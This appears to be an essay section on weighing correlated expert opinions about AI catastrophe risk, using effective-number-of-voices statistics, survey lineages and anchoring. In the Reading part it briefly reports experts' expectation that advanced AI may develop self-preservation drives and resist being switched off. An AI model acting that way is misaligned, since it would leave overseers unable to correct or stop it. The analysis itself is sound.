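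Competent people often agree because they are competent. If two students work on the same problems and each gets five in six right, they must agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they have never met. The test of independence is therefore whether one opinion helps to predict the other *once the truth is fixed*. If it doesn't, the opinions are conditionally independent.

We can apply this test even though nobody knows the truth about AI. All researchers are answering the same question about the same world, so the truth alone can't explain why one group of them differs from the rest. In the 2024 survey, slightly less than half of the researchers put the risk below 10%. Suppose 19 out of 20 people from Lena's doctoral group do so. Then knowing where Omar studied makes his low estimate much easier to predict, and something in the group must account for the difference. It might be better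 evidence, but if so, everyone in the group is probably relying on the same evidence.

The test applies to each opinion separately, not to a person's opinions as a whole. Barnett describes a student who copies his neighbour's answer when she is most confident and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement adds evidence only when she was less sure. Omar might likewise accept Lena's estimate whenever she sounds sure that the danger is tiny, but think hard about it if she says 20%. In that case, their agreement on 20% would be better evidence for a figure near 20% than their agreement on 2% would be for a figure near 2%.

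If Omar had said 30%, his answer would have been surprising for someone in this group. Such disagreement can be valuable because he may have seen something the others missed. It may also mean nothing, as with the student with the die, so the pessimist should ask Omar for his reasons.

In some cases agreement is worth more than it would be between independent people. Barnett imagines two reliable students who disagree with each other as often as their accuracy allows. They never agree on a wrong answer, so when they do agree, they must be right. In his milder and more realistic case, two students have different strengths and almost never make mistakes in the same area. Likewise, if a critic who looks for faults in everything Lena writes also arrives at 2%, his agreement should impress the pessimist more than Omar's.

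### Common causes

Lena and Omar may have been in the group in different years and never spoken. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains why opinions like theirs could still be dependent. In one of its examples, sunny weather makes jurors think better of the defendant. Suppose the defendant is guilty, but one juror thinks he is innocent. That opinion is evidence that the day is sunny, so it is more likely that the next juror also thinks he is innocent. The weather has influenced both jurors, even though they haven't influenced each other.

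Dietrich and Spiekermann's remedy is to hold fixed the truth and everything else that affects more than one opinion. If no opinion influences another or the outcome, any remaining differences usually come from private causes, such as how well each juror slept, and the opinions are then independent. For Lena and Omar, the common causes may include their supervisor's views, the group's reading list and the kinds of failure the group studied. The pessimist can't hold all of these fixed, but she can ask what Omar would probably have said if he had studied elsewhere.

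Evidence is also a common cause of opinions, and it can mislead everyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative. Adding more doctors to the team would not help. They call a question "easy" if people tend to get it right and "hard" if the shared evidence tends to lead them astray. They prove that when there are questions of both kinds, the chance that a group's majority is right approaches the share of easy questions as the group grows. If the opinions were independent once the truth is fixed, that chance would approach certainty.

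For example, suppose four questions in five are easy, and each person is right 70% of the time on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. A single person is then right 62% of the time, and the majority of an enormous group is right 80% of the time. If the risk from AI were such a question, the majority's view would have a ratio of only 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), which would lower the pessimist's estimate from 95% to about 83%.

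A catastrophe that hasn't happened can't influence anyone's opinion today, so opinions about AI can be evidence about the future only if they respond to facts that will help determine it, such as how hard advanced systems are to control. In a poisoning case that Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss, jurors learn that the defendant had bought cyanide. The purchase helped bring about the murder, and it also makes the jurors suspect him. A supervisor's dislike of alarming headlines would influence his students' estimates, but it wouldn't help determine whether a catastrophe happens.

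Opinions can also influence the outcome, as when predictions of a bank run cause one. If low estimates persuade companies to take fewer precautions, they make a catastrophe more likely, so the risk the researchers are judging depends partly on their opinions.

### Copying, shared evidence and shared method

Lena's and Omar's opinions could be dependent because one copied the other, they have the same evidence, or they use the same method. How much to discount the second opinion depends on which of these reasons apply.

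The simplest explanation for two matching estimates is copying. In a doctoral group, both students quite likely took the 2% from their supervisor. If so, the pessimist has heard only the supervisor's opinion, plus some evidence that two people who know him trust his judgement. She can test for this by asking Omar why he says 2% and not 10%. If he can't explain it, he probably didn't work it out himself.

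If two people form separate opinions from the same evidence, the second opinion is a check on whether the first person understood the evidence, but not on whether the evidence is right. Suppose a report has a 90% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and each reader independently has an 80% chance of understanding it correctly. With no other information, you should be 74% confident in one reader's answer. If a second reader agrees, that rises to 85%, and with a third to 89%. It can never pass 90%, however many readers agree, because they all rely on the same report.

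Alves and Posselt describe Lackey's case of two experts who separately read a new book and accept its claim. Lackey is right that hearing from both gives an outsider more reason to believe the claim than hearing from one. But even if a hundred experts accept the claim after reading only that book, the outsider should keep nearly all her doubts about the book.

Lena and Omar's reliance on the same evidence matters less when the pessimist has it too. If all three have read the same papers on AI risk, they disagree about what the papers support, and a second careful reader is a check on the pessimist's interpretation. Her 95% should already allow for the possibility that the papers are misleading. If Lena and Omar instead rely on an unpublished experiment that the pessimist hasn't seen, their agreement is a check on how they read the results, but any flaw in the experiment affects them both.

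A shared method is harder to detect, because people who use it may work alone, with different data, and still make the same mistake. Barnett gives the example of a teacher who explains some topics well and others badly. Her students tend to get the same problems right and wrong, even though nobody copies. Suppose Lena and Omar's supervisor taught them to estimate the danger of a new technology from how often earlier technologies caused disasters on a comparable scale. Nearly everyone who uses that method will arrive at a low number. If AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that affects this risk, the method fails for both of them, and Omar won't discover this by rechecking Lena's calculation.

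The philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. He values both because they allow a greater variety of criticism and so make a mistaken consensus less likely. Omar may have decided entirely for himself and still have no criticism that Lena hasn't thought of. Someone who estimated the risk differently, say by studying how AI systems behave when they can gain from deceiving people, would test Lena's 2% better than ten more of her former colleagues would.

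### Oxford, Harvard and where a belief comes from

The pessimist has been judging other people's opinions, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar problem about his own. He had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine was the distinction's best-known critic, mostly rejected it. Cohen thought this could hardly be an accident. He would probably have rejected the distinction himself if he had gone to Harvard, which disturbed him.

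The influence of Cohen's training on his belief was not enough reason for him to give it up, or to hold it much less firmly. Every belief that people learn from others depends on whom they learned it from. A doctor would probably have different views about infections if she had studied under faith healers, but that gives her no reason to doubt the views she holds. The best reply to Cohen's worry is that training undermines a belief only if it would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. This is Goldman's test again, with the teacher as leader and the student as follower. Medical schools pass it because their methods have a record of curing people, which outsiders can check.

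This reply is convincing for medicine but less convincing for Cohen's case. An outsider has no record to check of how well Oxford or Harvard settles such questions. It would also be circular to conclude that Oxford teaches the subject better only because its graduates hold the right view of the distinction. So learning where his belief came from should have weakened it somewhat. He could no longer treat his Oxford colleagues' agreement as much extra support, and equally able people with different training had reached the opposite conclusion. He could still rely on the arguments, as long as he had examined them in a way that might have changed his mind.

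Lena and Omar are in much the same position as Cohen. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether a new kind of intelligence will cause a catastrophe. If they learn that people from another good group mostly say 20%, they should become less sure of 2%, unless they have a reason to think their training is better other than the low estimates it produces. The same applies to a pessimist who formed her view among people who are nearly all close to 95%. Her friends' agreement was as predictable as Omar's, so if she discounts his opinion, she has to discount theirs equally.

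## Calculating the effective number of voices

AI Impacts collected 1,489 answers to its questions about extinction, so the pessimist can't ask every respondent about teachers and methods, as she could with Lena and Omar. She can still estimate how similar the respondents' mistakes are likely to be, and use that to calculate how many independent opinions their answers are equivalent to.

### From one estimate to many

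The calculation uses *log odds*, the base-10 logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a risk estimate of 50% is 0, 10% is about −0.95, 1% is about −2, and the pessimist's 95% is about 1.3. Multiplying the odds by ten always adds 1. Percentages are less suitable for averaging errors, because someone who says 2% can be at most two percentage points too high but up to 98 too low.

Each researcher's estimate, in log odds, has three parts:

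estimate = truth + shared error + private error

The truth here means the answer that a perfectly informed and careful judge would give today. The *shared error* is the part of a researcher's error that everyone in the group has in common, perhaps because they all learned the same method. The *private error* is the part specific to that researcher, who might have misremembered a paper or filled in the survey on a gloomy day.

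Statisticians measure the typical size of an error by its *variance*, which is the average squared error if the errors average zero. Let S be the variance of the shared error and P the variance of the private error.

1. One researcher's total error has a variance of S + P, because the two parts have nothing to do with each other.
2. Two researchers have only the shared part in common. Their *error correlation*, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is therefore S ÷ (S + P). It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are identical.
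3. Now average the estimates of n researchers. Each estimate contains the same shared error, so averaging leaves it untouched. The private errors partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to P ÷ n. The average has an error variance of S + P ÷ n.
4. If m researchers of the same individual accuracy had fully independent errors, their average would have an error variance of (S + P) ÷ m.

The effective number of voices is the m that makes the variances in steps 3 and 4 equal. Solving for it and writing the result in terms of ρ gives

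effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, P ÷ n shrinks toward zero while S stays the same, so the effective number of voices approaches (S + P) ÷ S, which is 1/ρ, but never exceeds it.

The researchers make only one shared error on this question, so S, the variance of that error, is easiest to understand as a measure of the pessimist's ignorance about it. She doesn't know the error's direction or size, and S is the value she should expect its square to have.

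### Streets, experts and odds

The statistician Leslie Kish applied the denominator of this formula to survey sampling in 1965. Pollsters save money by interviewing several households on one street, but neighbours tend to be alike, so fifteen of them provide less information than fifteen households from all over the country. According to the UN Statistics Division, Kish coined the term *design effect* for the variance of a result from a clustered sample divided by its variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005) gives his formula as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of people in each cluster. If a pollster interviews 15 households on each of 100 streets and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.7, and the 1,500 interviews provide as much information as about 880 from a simple random sample.

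A pollster can get more information by visiting more streets, but if all AI researchers share an error, the whole field is like a single street with 1,489 households. With the same ρ of 0.05, their answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent experts would be as precise as a given set of dependent ones. They found that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, reports that Clemen and Winkler's result for equally correlated experts is the formula above. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call it surprising how little one more correlated expert usually adds.

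So far the formula describes the accuracy of an average, but the pessimist wants to know how many times to multiply her odds. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, connects the two. In his model, experts' log odds scatter around one level if an event will happen and around another if it won't. If the experts are well calibrated and equally correlated, the right overall shift in log odds is their average shift multiplied by the effective number. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two such experts put it at 70% and 80%. The combined probability is 90% if their errors are unrelated, higher than either estimate because each expert adds information to the other's, but only 76%, close to their average, if their errors have a correlation of 0.95.

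Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten experts and tried a method that treats them all as independent. The method did as well as his own model when the experts were independent. But when they weren't, its scores fell steeply as he added experts, just as a hundred mild opinions made the pessimist far too confident.

### What 1,489 answers are worth

Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers' risk estimates, so the table gives a range of values.

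| Error correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,489 people | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,489 | none |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers would hardly notice a correlation of 0.02 between their estimates, but it reduces the effective number of voices by 97%. At a correlation of 0.1, the first 81 people count as nine independent voices, and the other 1,408 together add less than one. If AI Impacts surveyed twice as many researchers at the same correlation, it would gain about 0.03 of a voice.

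An informed outsider can add much more than another AI researcher. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and an outsider is as accurate as a typical researcher, but her errors are uncorrelated with the researchers' errors. Including her raises the effective number of voices from 3.3 to 4.3, while including another thousand AI researchers would raise it by about 0.002. Even if her error variance were twice as large as a researcher's, she would add half a voice. A random passer-by is independent too, but his error would probably be so large that he would add almost nothing.

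Broomell and Budescu describe a similar finding by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals available.

However, the pessimist benefits from the outsider only by giving her enough weight. In a plain average of 1,490 people, one person makes no visible difference. The best average at ρ = 0.3 gives her about 23% of the weight, as much as 447 of the researchers combined. A survey that counts everyone equally loses most of this benefit, even if it includes a few people from unrelated backgrounds.

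### When people err in lineages

Treating the field as one street is too simple if it has several schools of thought. A *lineage* is a line of teachers, students and close collaborators through which methods and assumptions pass. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone in a lineage makes exactly the same error and that different lineages make unrelated errors. A lineage with 40% of the researchers then supplies 40% of the average, so it multiplies its error by 0.4 and the variance of that error by 0.4², or 0.16. Adding up the lineages gives

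effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If four lineages contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the researchers, the squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The squares add up to 0.30, so the effective number of voices is 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

That is also the ceiling for ρ = 0.3, because the average error correlation across pairs of researchers is 0.3. Two researchers picked at random have a 0.30 chance of belonging to the same lineage. Pairs from the same lineage have an error correlation of 1, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.

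Four lineages of equal size would count as four voices. Unequal sizes reduce the effective number, sometimes by a great deal. If one lineage has half the researchers and 99 small ones divide the rest equally, the hundred lineages count as just under four voices. Surveys with unequal clusters have the same problem. According to Statistics Canada, the average cluster in the Norwegian part of the European Social Survey had about 19 people, but cluster sizes varied so much that the right value to use in Kish's formula was 44.

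The figure of 3.3 applies when each researcher's estimate counts equally, which gives larger lineages more weight. If the pessimist knew which lineage each researcher belonged to, she could average the estimates within each lineage and then weight the four averages equally, which would give her four effective voices from the same estimates.

In practice, researchers within a lineage disagree, and researchers in different lineages read the same papers. Suppose the error correlation is 0.6 within a lineage and 0.1 between lineages. With the same four shares, the average correlation is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, so a large group of researchers counts as about four independent voices. Dividing the researchers into more lineages would raise that number, but the 0.1 correlation between lineages would keep it below ten.

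Influence can create a shared error where none existed. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) gives an example with three experts who forecast 1, 5 and 3, an average of 3. Before they report, the expert who said 5 talks to each of the other two, who don't talk to each other. If each expert then reports the average of the forecasts they know, the reports are 3, 3 and 4. Their average rises to 3.33 because both of the others have moved towards the expert who said 5, giving her more than her share of influence.

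In a larger group this effect can be severe. Suppose a hundred researchers have independent errors, and 99 of them average their own estimate with that of one admired figure, who in turn takes the average of all hundred. Her private error then makes up half of everyone else's estimate, and the average of the hundred reports is worth about four independent voices. If everyone had instead consulted the same number of colleagues, with nobody at the centre, the reports would still have become more alike, but their average would have been as accurate as if nobody had consulted anyone. Fernandes proves that such evenly connected networks do the least damage to accuracy and that, among sparse networks, those built around one person do the most. So the pessimist has more reason to worry that AI researchers all listen to the same few people than that they talk to each other a lot.

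Climate scientists also have to account for lineages, and theirs are better documented. Research centres copy code from one another's models, and Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, warn that this makes the models' results statistically dependent. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models' simulations of the late twentieth century with observations. The nine pairs of models with especially similar errors came from the same centre or shared code. After removing the error common to all the models, the 24 were equivalent to about 7.5 or 9 independent models, depending on the method. With the common error left in, one of the two methods gave only three or four.

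Even those figures are higher than Kish's formula would give, because the method behind them squares each correlation, so weak correlations count for little. Pairs of models had an average error correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity they simulated. At those values, Kish's formula would make the 24 models equivalent to between 1.6 and 4.3 independent models.

### Why wide disagreement is no reassurance

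Pennell and Reichler could see the models' common error because they had observations to compare the models with. A survey of risk estimates has nothing similar, so an optimist could easily mistake disagreement for independence. The answers to the AI Impacts survey run from almost nothing to well over 50%, but that range doesn't show that the respondents' errors are mostly independent, or that they haven't absorbed the same doctrine.

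But the spread of the answers depends only on the private errors, however large the shared error is. Every answer contains the same truth and the same shared error, so both cancel when you subtract one answer from another.

Suppose the right answer is 30%, but a shared assumption leads every researcher to divide the odds by ten, so the typical estimate is 4%. Suppose also that private errors typically multiply or divide a person's odds by five. About two-thirds of the researchers will give answers between 1% and 18%, and roughly one in thirteen will say 30% or more. The field will look deeply divided. The survey results would be the same if the right answer were 4% and the researchers had the same private errors but no shared one.

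Economists face this problem when they use disagreement between forecasters to measure uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that the uncertainty of a combined forecast equals the disagreement plus the expected variability of future shocks that affect all the forecasters. Disagreement is therefore a better measure when conditions are stable and the forecast looks only a short way ahead, and an open-ended forecast about a new kind of technology is close to the worst case.

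The effective number is meaningful only together with the reliability of a single voice, because more private error can raise it without making the group's average more accurate. With S = 0.3 and P = 0.7, ρ is 0.3 and a large group counts as 3.3 voices. If P rises to 2.7, ρ falls to 0.1 and the group counts as ten voices. But each of these voices now has an error variance of 3 instead of 1, so the average still has an error variance of 0.3.

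### Finding ρ

You need many questions with known answers to separate shared error from truth. On a single question, you can see how far the group's average was from the truth, but not whether errors of that size are usual.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models to 529 such questions, all about quantities that one can only estimate roughly. On any one question, a single model's answers scattered almost independently around their own average, but that average was usually wrong. Over all the questions, two answers from the same model had an error correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers were worth 1.1 independent ones, rather than the thirty that the scatter alone might suggest. Combining thirty answers reduced the error of a typical model by 1.7%. If each model's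 errors had been independent and had averaged zero on every question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

Using different models helped less than you might expect. The errors of two different models still had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let groups of models see each other's answers and revise their own. Three rounds reduced the disagreement within a group by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Researchers who discussed the risk for a weekend and came to agree on 3% might likewise have kept a mistake they all shared.

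The errors of language models are probably more alike than people's. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels of human experts who had answered questions from their own fields, whose true answers were known or later became known. He looked at where the true value fell within each expert's range of uncertainty, and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If that figure applied to AI risk, any number of researchers would count as at most 2.6 independent voices. It may well not apply, because these experts were estimating measurable quantities in established fields, and the figure comes from positions in a range, not from log odds.

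Cooke insists on measuring the correlation between experts' *errors*, not between their opinions. Experts on a volcano will all give large numbers for the volume of an eruption and small ones for the weekly growth of the volcano's dome. Their answers are strongly correlated because they all know something about volcanoes, and that is no reason to discount them.

The two kinds of correlation are easy to confuse, since many published figures are for the forecasts themselves rather than their errors. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages for a series of years. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Putting 0.60 into the formula would make the 13 people count as 1.6 voices, but their forecasts agreed partly because business really was better in some years than in others. The correlation between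 their errors could have been much lower, or higher.

No one will know whether AI causes a catastrophe until it is too late for the answer to be useful. The pessimist therefore has to estimate ρ from other questions, such as researchers' forecasts of nearer events whose outcomes are now known, and assume that the researchers' errors are about as correlated on catastrophe as on those questions.

### Where the formula is too simple

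The formula assumes that every pair of researchers has the same error correlation, but it still gives the right value for a plain average when some pairs are closer than others, because *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) derives it using the *average* correlation. When the correlations differ, as in the case of the lineages and the outsider, someone who knows more about the pairs can combine the answers better than a plain average does.

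The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally skilled. If ρ is 0.3 and a typical researcher's error variance is 1, the error variance of the average stays above 0.3 however many researchers are included. A specialist with an error variance of 0.25 would be more accurate on her own than all 1,489 researchers together. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested thousands of mixtures of language models, and none was significantly better than a team made up of the best single model. Cooke advises looking for better experts rather than bigger crowds, which is hard to do for AI risk because nobody knows who the better experts are.

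The model treats every private difference as a mistake, but some differences are information. Suppose Lena and Omar both start at even odds. Lena has seen an experiment that halves the odds of catastrophe, and Omar has seen an unrelated one that also halves them. Each estimates 33%, so their average is also 33%. Together, though, the two experiments reduce the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%. In one test in *Partial Information Framework* (2015), methods that averaged the forecasts stopped improving after about 30 forecasters, while a method that searched for what each person knew kept improving. The pessimist would therefore be wrong to apply a low ceiling to researchers who each had important unpublished results, though few survey respondents are likely to be in that position.

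In the model, the shared error is as likely to raise the researchers' estimates as to lower them. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, the error probably lowers the estimates, and the pessimist should correct for that separately, because a smaller effective number of voices makes her less sure of the researchers' average but doesn't change it.

Finally, variance is a good summary only if huge errors are rare, and Cooke found that they weren't among his experts. When he measured errors as percentages of the true value, ever larger ones kept appearing, and the average error did not stabilize as he added forecasts. Log odds shrink such extremes, since an error of a factor of 1,000 counts as 3 instead of 1,000, but a few extreme answers could still distort an estimate of ρ.

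### A small number is not zero

The 1,489 answers may be worth only three or four voices, but that is not a reason for a pessimist to ignore them. Even if ρ is 1 and every researcher makes exactly the same error, the effective number is 1, and she should update on the survey as she would on the opinion of one informed person. To give it no weight, she would need separate evidence that a single researcher's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.

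The same limit applies to her own side. If ρ is 0.5 among near-certain pessimists, together they count as at most two independent voices.

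## Looking for shared sources of opinion among AI researchers

How large ρ is for AI researchers depends on how much their opinions come from the same sources, which could include advisers, reading, published figures and colleagues. There is some evidence about reading and conversation, but hardly any about advisers.

### Advisers and co-authors

No published study seems to relate AI researchers' risk estimates to who supervised them or who their co-authors are. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. It uses co-authorship instead of citations because co-authors engage fully with each other's ideas. Its networks don't include researchers' opinions about risk, though.

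Someone could combine a map like this with survey answers and check whether co-authors give closer estimates than strangers do. This would be difficult because the network of authors is sparse. *Mind the Gap!* had to leave out everyone with only one paper, 78% of the authors, to make the network dense enough to analyse. Even if co-authors did give closer estimates, the reason would be unclear, since people may choose co-authors who already agree with them. A study of doctoral advisers would have less of this problem, because many students choose an adviser before they have a view on AI risk. Either study could detect only differences between groups, so it would miss a mistake that every group teaches.

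In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of AI risk. This is only weak evidence that teachers influence researchers' estimates, because the continent where someone studied is a very crude proxy for who taught them, and people in Asia also read different news.

The best-known case of shared lineage seems to count against the idea that AI researchers who trained together hold similar opinions about risk. Yann LeCun worked in Geoffrey Hinton's Toronto laboratory as a young researcher in the late 1980s, and the two later shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe below 1%. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people who were less worried. On his own estimate, Hinton's odds are about a hundred times LeCun's.

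So shared training doesn't fix people's opinions for life. But a single pair is poor evidence about the average pair, especially since people bring up Hinton and LeCun because they disagree. Suppose that the estimates of two people from the same lineage, in log odds, have a correlation of 0.3. A field with only one lineage would then be worth at most 3.3 independent estimates, however many people were in it. Yet the typical gap between two of its members would still be √0.7, or 84%, of the gap between two people whose estimates were independent. That difference is too small to notice without comparing a great many pairs.

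Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% already includes his colleagues' opinions, so anyone who counts it alongside their estimates counts those opinions twice. It would be better to use his own figure of over 50%.

### Reading

Field's survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, provides the most detailed evidence on what researchers have read. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters. In the cluster Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

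The statements in each cluster are logically connected, so each side could have reached its opinions without learning them as a package. For example, someone who believes that an AI system has no goals has a good reason to believe that it won't resist being switched off. The effective number of voices depends on whether different people's errors are correlated, and the clusters show only that one person's answers to different questions are correlated.

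The respondents in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation. The contrast looks sharper for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people). Of those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well, so the 15% is about four people. Field's ten or so safety researchers probably make up a good part of the 25, and they may have been worried before they read about AI safety.

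In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and 37% knew at least a little about it, so the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it is easy to misuse. In addition, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems, which is close to what the term describes. Some researchers evidently accept the idea without knowing its name, so they know more about it than their familiarity with the term suggests.

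Even so, many of them share this gap, which affects how much weight their agreement carries. If a hundred researchers give low estimates and none of them has come across a certain argument for a high one, their agreement is no evidence that the argument fails, because none of them has tested it.

Researchers' unfamiliarity with the safety literature doesn't show that their low estimates are wrong. Few astronomers know the technical terms of astrology, but people don't trust their opinion of horoscopes any less for it. People who build AI systems may have good grounds for a low estimate that have nothing to do with the safety literature. Their low estimates may also explain why they haven't read it, since people who find the danger far-fetched are unlikely to read about it. To show that unfamiliarity with the literature lowers researchers' estimates, someone would have to get them to read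 it and see whether their estimates rise.

Field tested whether reading about AI risk changes researchers' opinions by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a computer scientist; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale. The result makes it unlikely that a few paragraphs would transform researchers' opinions, but it doesn't show what a month of reading the literature would do.

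People who worry about AI risk also have reading in common. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. The reviewers looked for what the papers take for granted, and found bold claims with little support, models in which growth keeps accelerating, and descriptions of AI systems as if they were people. They also call the literature fragmented, so the papers don't seem to follow a single doctrine. But papers that differ on much else can still rest on the same assumption, and a reader who learned the subject from them would probably absorb it.

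### A familiar 5%

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. Any AI researcher who followed the news in January 2024 will have seen such a number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes that month's headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

A published figure that researchers all know could limit how informative their combined answers are. Suppose that each researcher's answer, in log odds, is three-quarters her own judgement and one-quarter the published figure. Averaging many answers removes the errors in their separate judgements but keeps a quarter of the published figure's error, and therefore a sixteenth of its variance. If the published figure is about as inaccurate as one researcher, any number of answers is worth at most 16 independent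 ones. If the published figure makes up half of each answer, the limit is four. A published median should be more accurate than one researcher, which would raise these limits, but only if the people surveyed for it were reasonably independent themselves.

Some evidence, including the lightning experiment by Karger and colleagues, suggests that anchoring happens. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and gave participants seven earlier forecasts and survey results on AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%.

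However, the tournament's *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, had the same list and finished with a median of 0.38%, so the list clearly didn't settle the matter for them. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that people had been influenced by a different number, the roughly 10% given by two well-known estimates in the background material. He thought that many participants took this for the "doomer" position and did not want to look crazier than that. Such an anchor would lower the highest estimates but not the low ones, a distortion that pessimists have reason to care about. This is only one person's impression, though.

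The AI Impacts surveys are evidence against a strong anchor at the published median of 5%. That figure got most of its publicity in 2024, but the median answer in December of that year was 10%. If researchers had been repeating the published figure, the median should have stayed near 5%. The answers in 2023 also varied too widely for most people to have copied one figure, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Many people answered exactly 5% or 10%, but people with no shared source often pick the same round numbers, which could explain this. AI Impacts could test for anchoring by telling a random half of its next respondents the previous median.

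The 241 language models are a useful comparison because their training text overlaps. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, their answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers who answered the same question. The models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely than the older ones. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, but the models didn't simply reproduce the researchers' published median of 5% for that question. Researchers are clearly not repeating a common text to nearly this extent. They could still share an error, though, because one that shifts all their answers by the same amount would not reduce the spread.

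### Colleagues and conversation

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment on how a group's estimates change when people can see each other's answers. The researchers asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions, such as how long the border with Italy is, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some students saw the group's average or everyone's answers, while others saw neither. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but as a group they became hardly more accurate.

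Becker and colleagues (2017) got a more hopeful result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They put 1,360 people into online networks, showed them the average answer of the people they were connected to, and let them revise their own. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the answers converged and their average became more accurate, because the people who were most accurate at the start changed their answers least. In networks with one person at the centre, the group's average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not this made it more accurate. This is roughly what we would expect from Fernandes's proof about networks.

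A pessimist can't dismiss the low estimates just because researchers talk to each other, since discussion can make a group more accurate if the people who hold firm are the ones who know most. In laboratory experiments where people estimate the length of a border, those who are sure of their answer have often looked at a map. AI researchers have nothing comparable to consult about risk, so those who don't change their estimates may only be stubborn.

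There is very little evidence of this kind from AI researchers' own workplaces. In Field's survey, academics and industry staff gave similar averages, and safety researchers gave lower ones. On whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to worry about, academics averaged 3.18, industry staff 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. On whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 2.93, 2.71 and 1.29, respectively. If working for a company had a big effect on opinions about these questions, industry staff should differ more from academics. But the survey had only about 18 people from industry, and the safety researchers may have chosen their careers because of their opinions.

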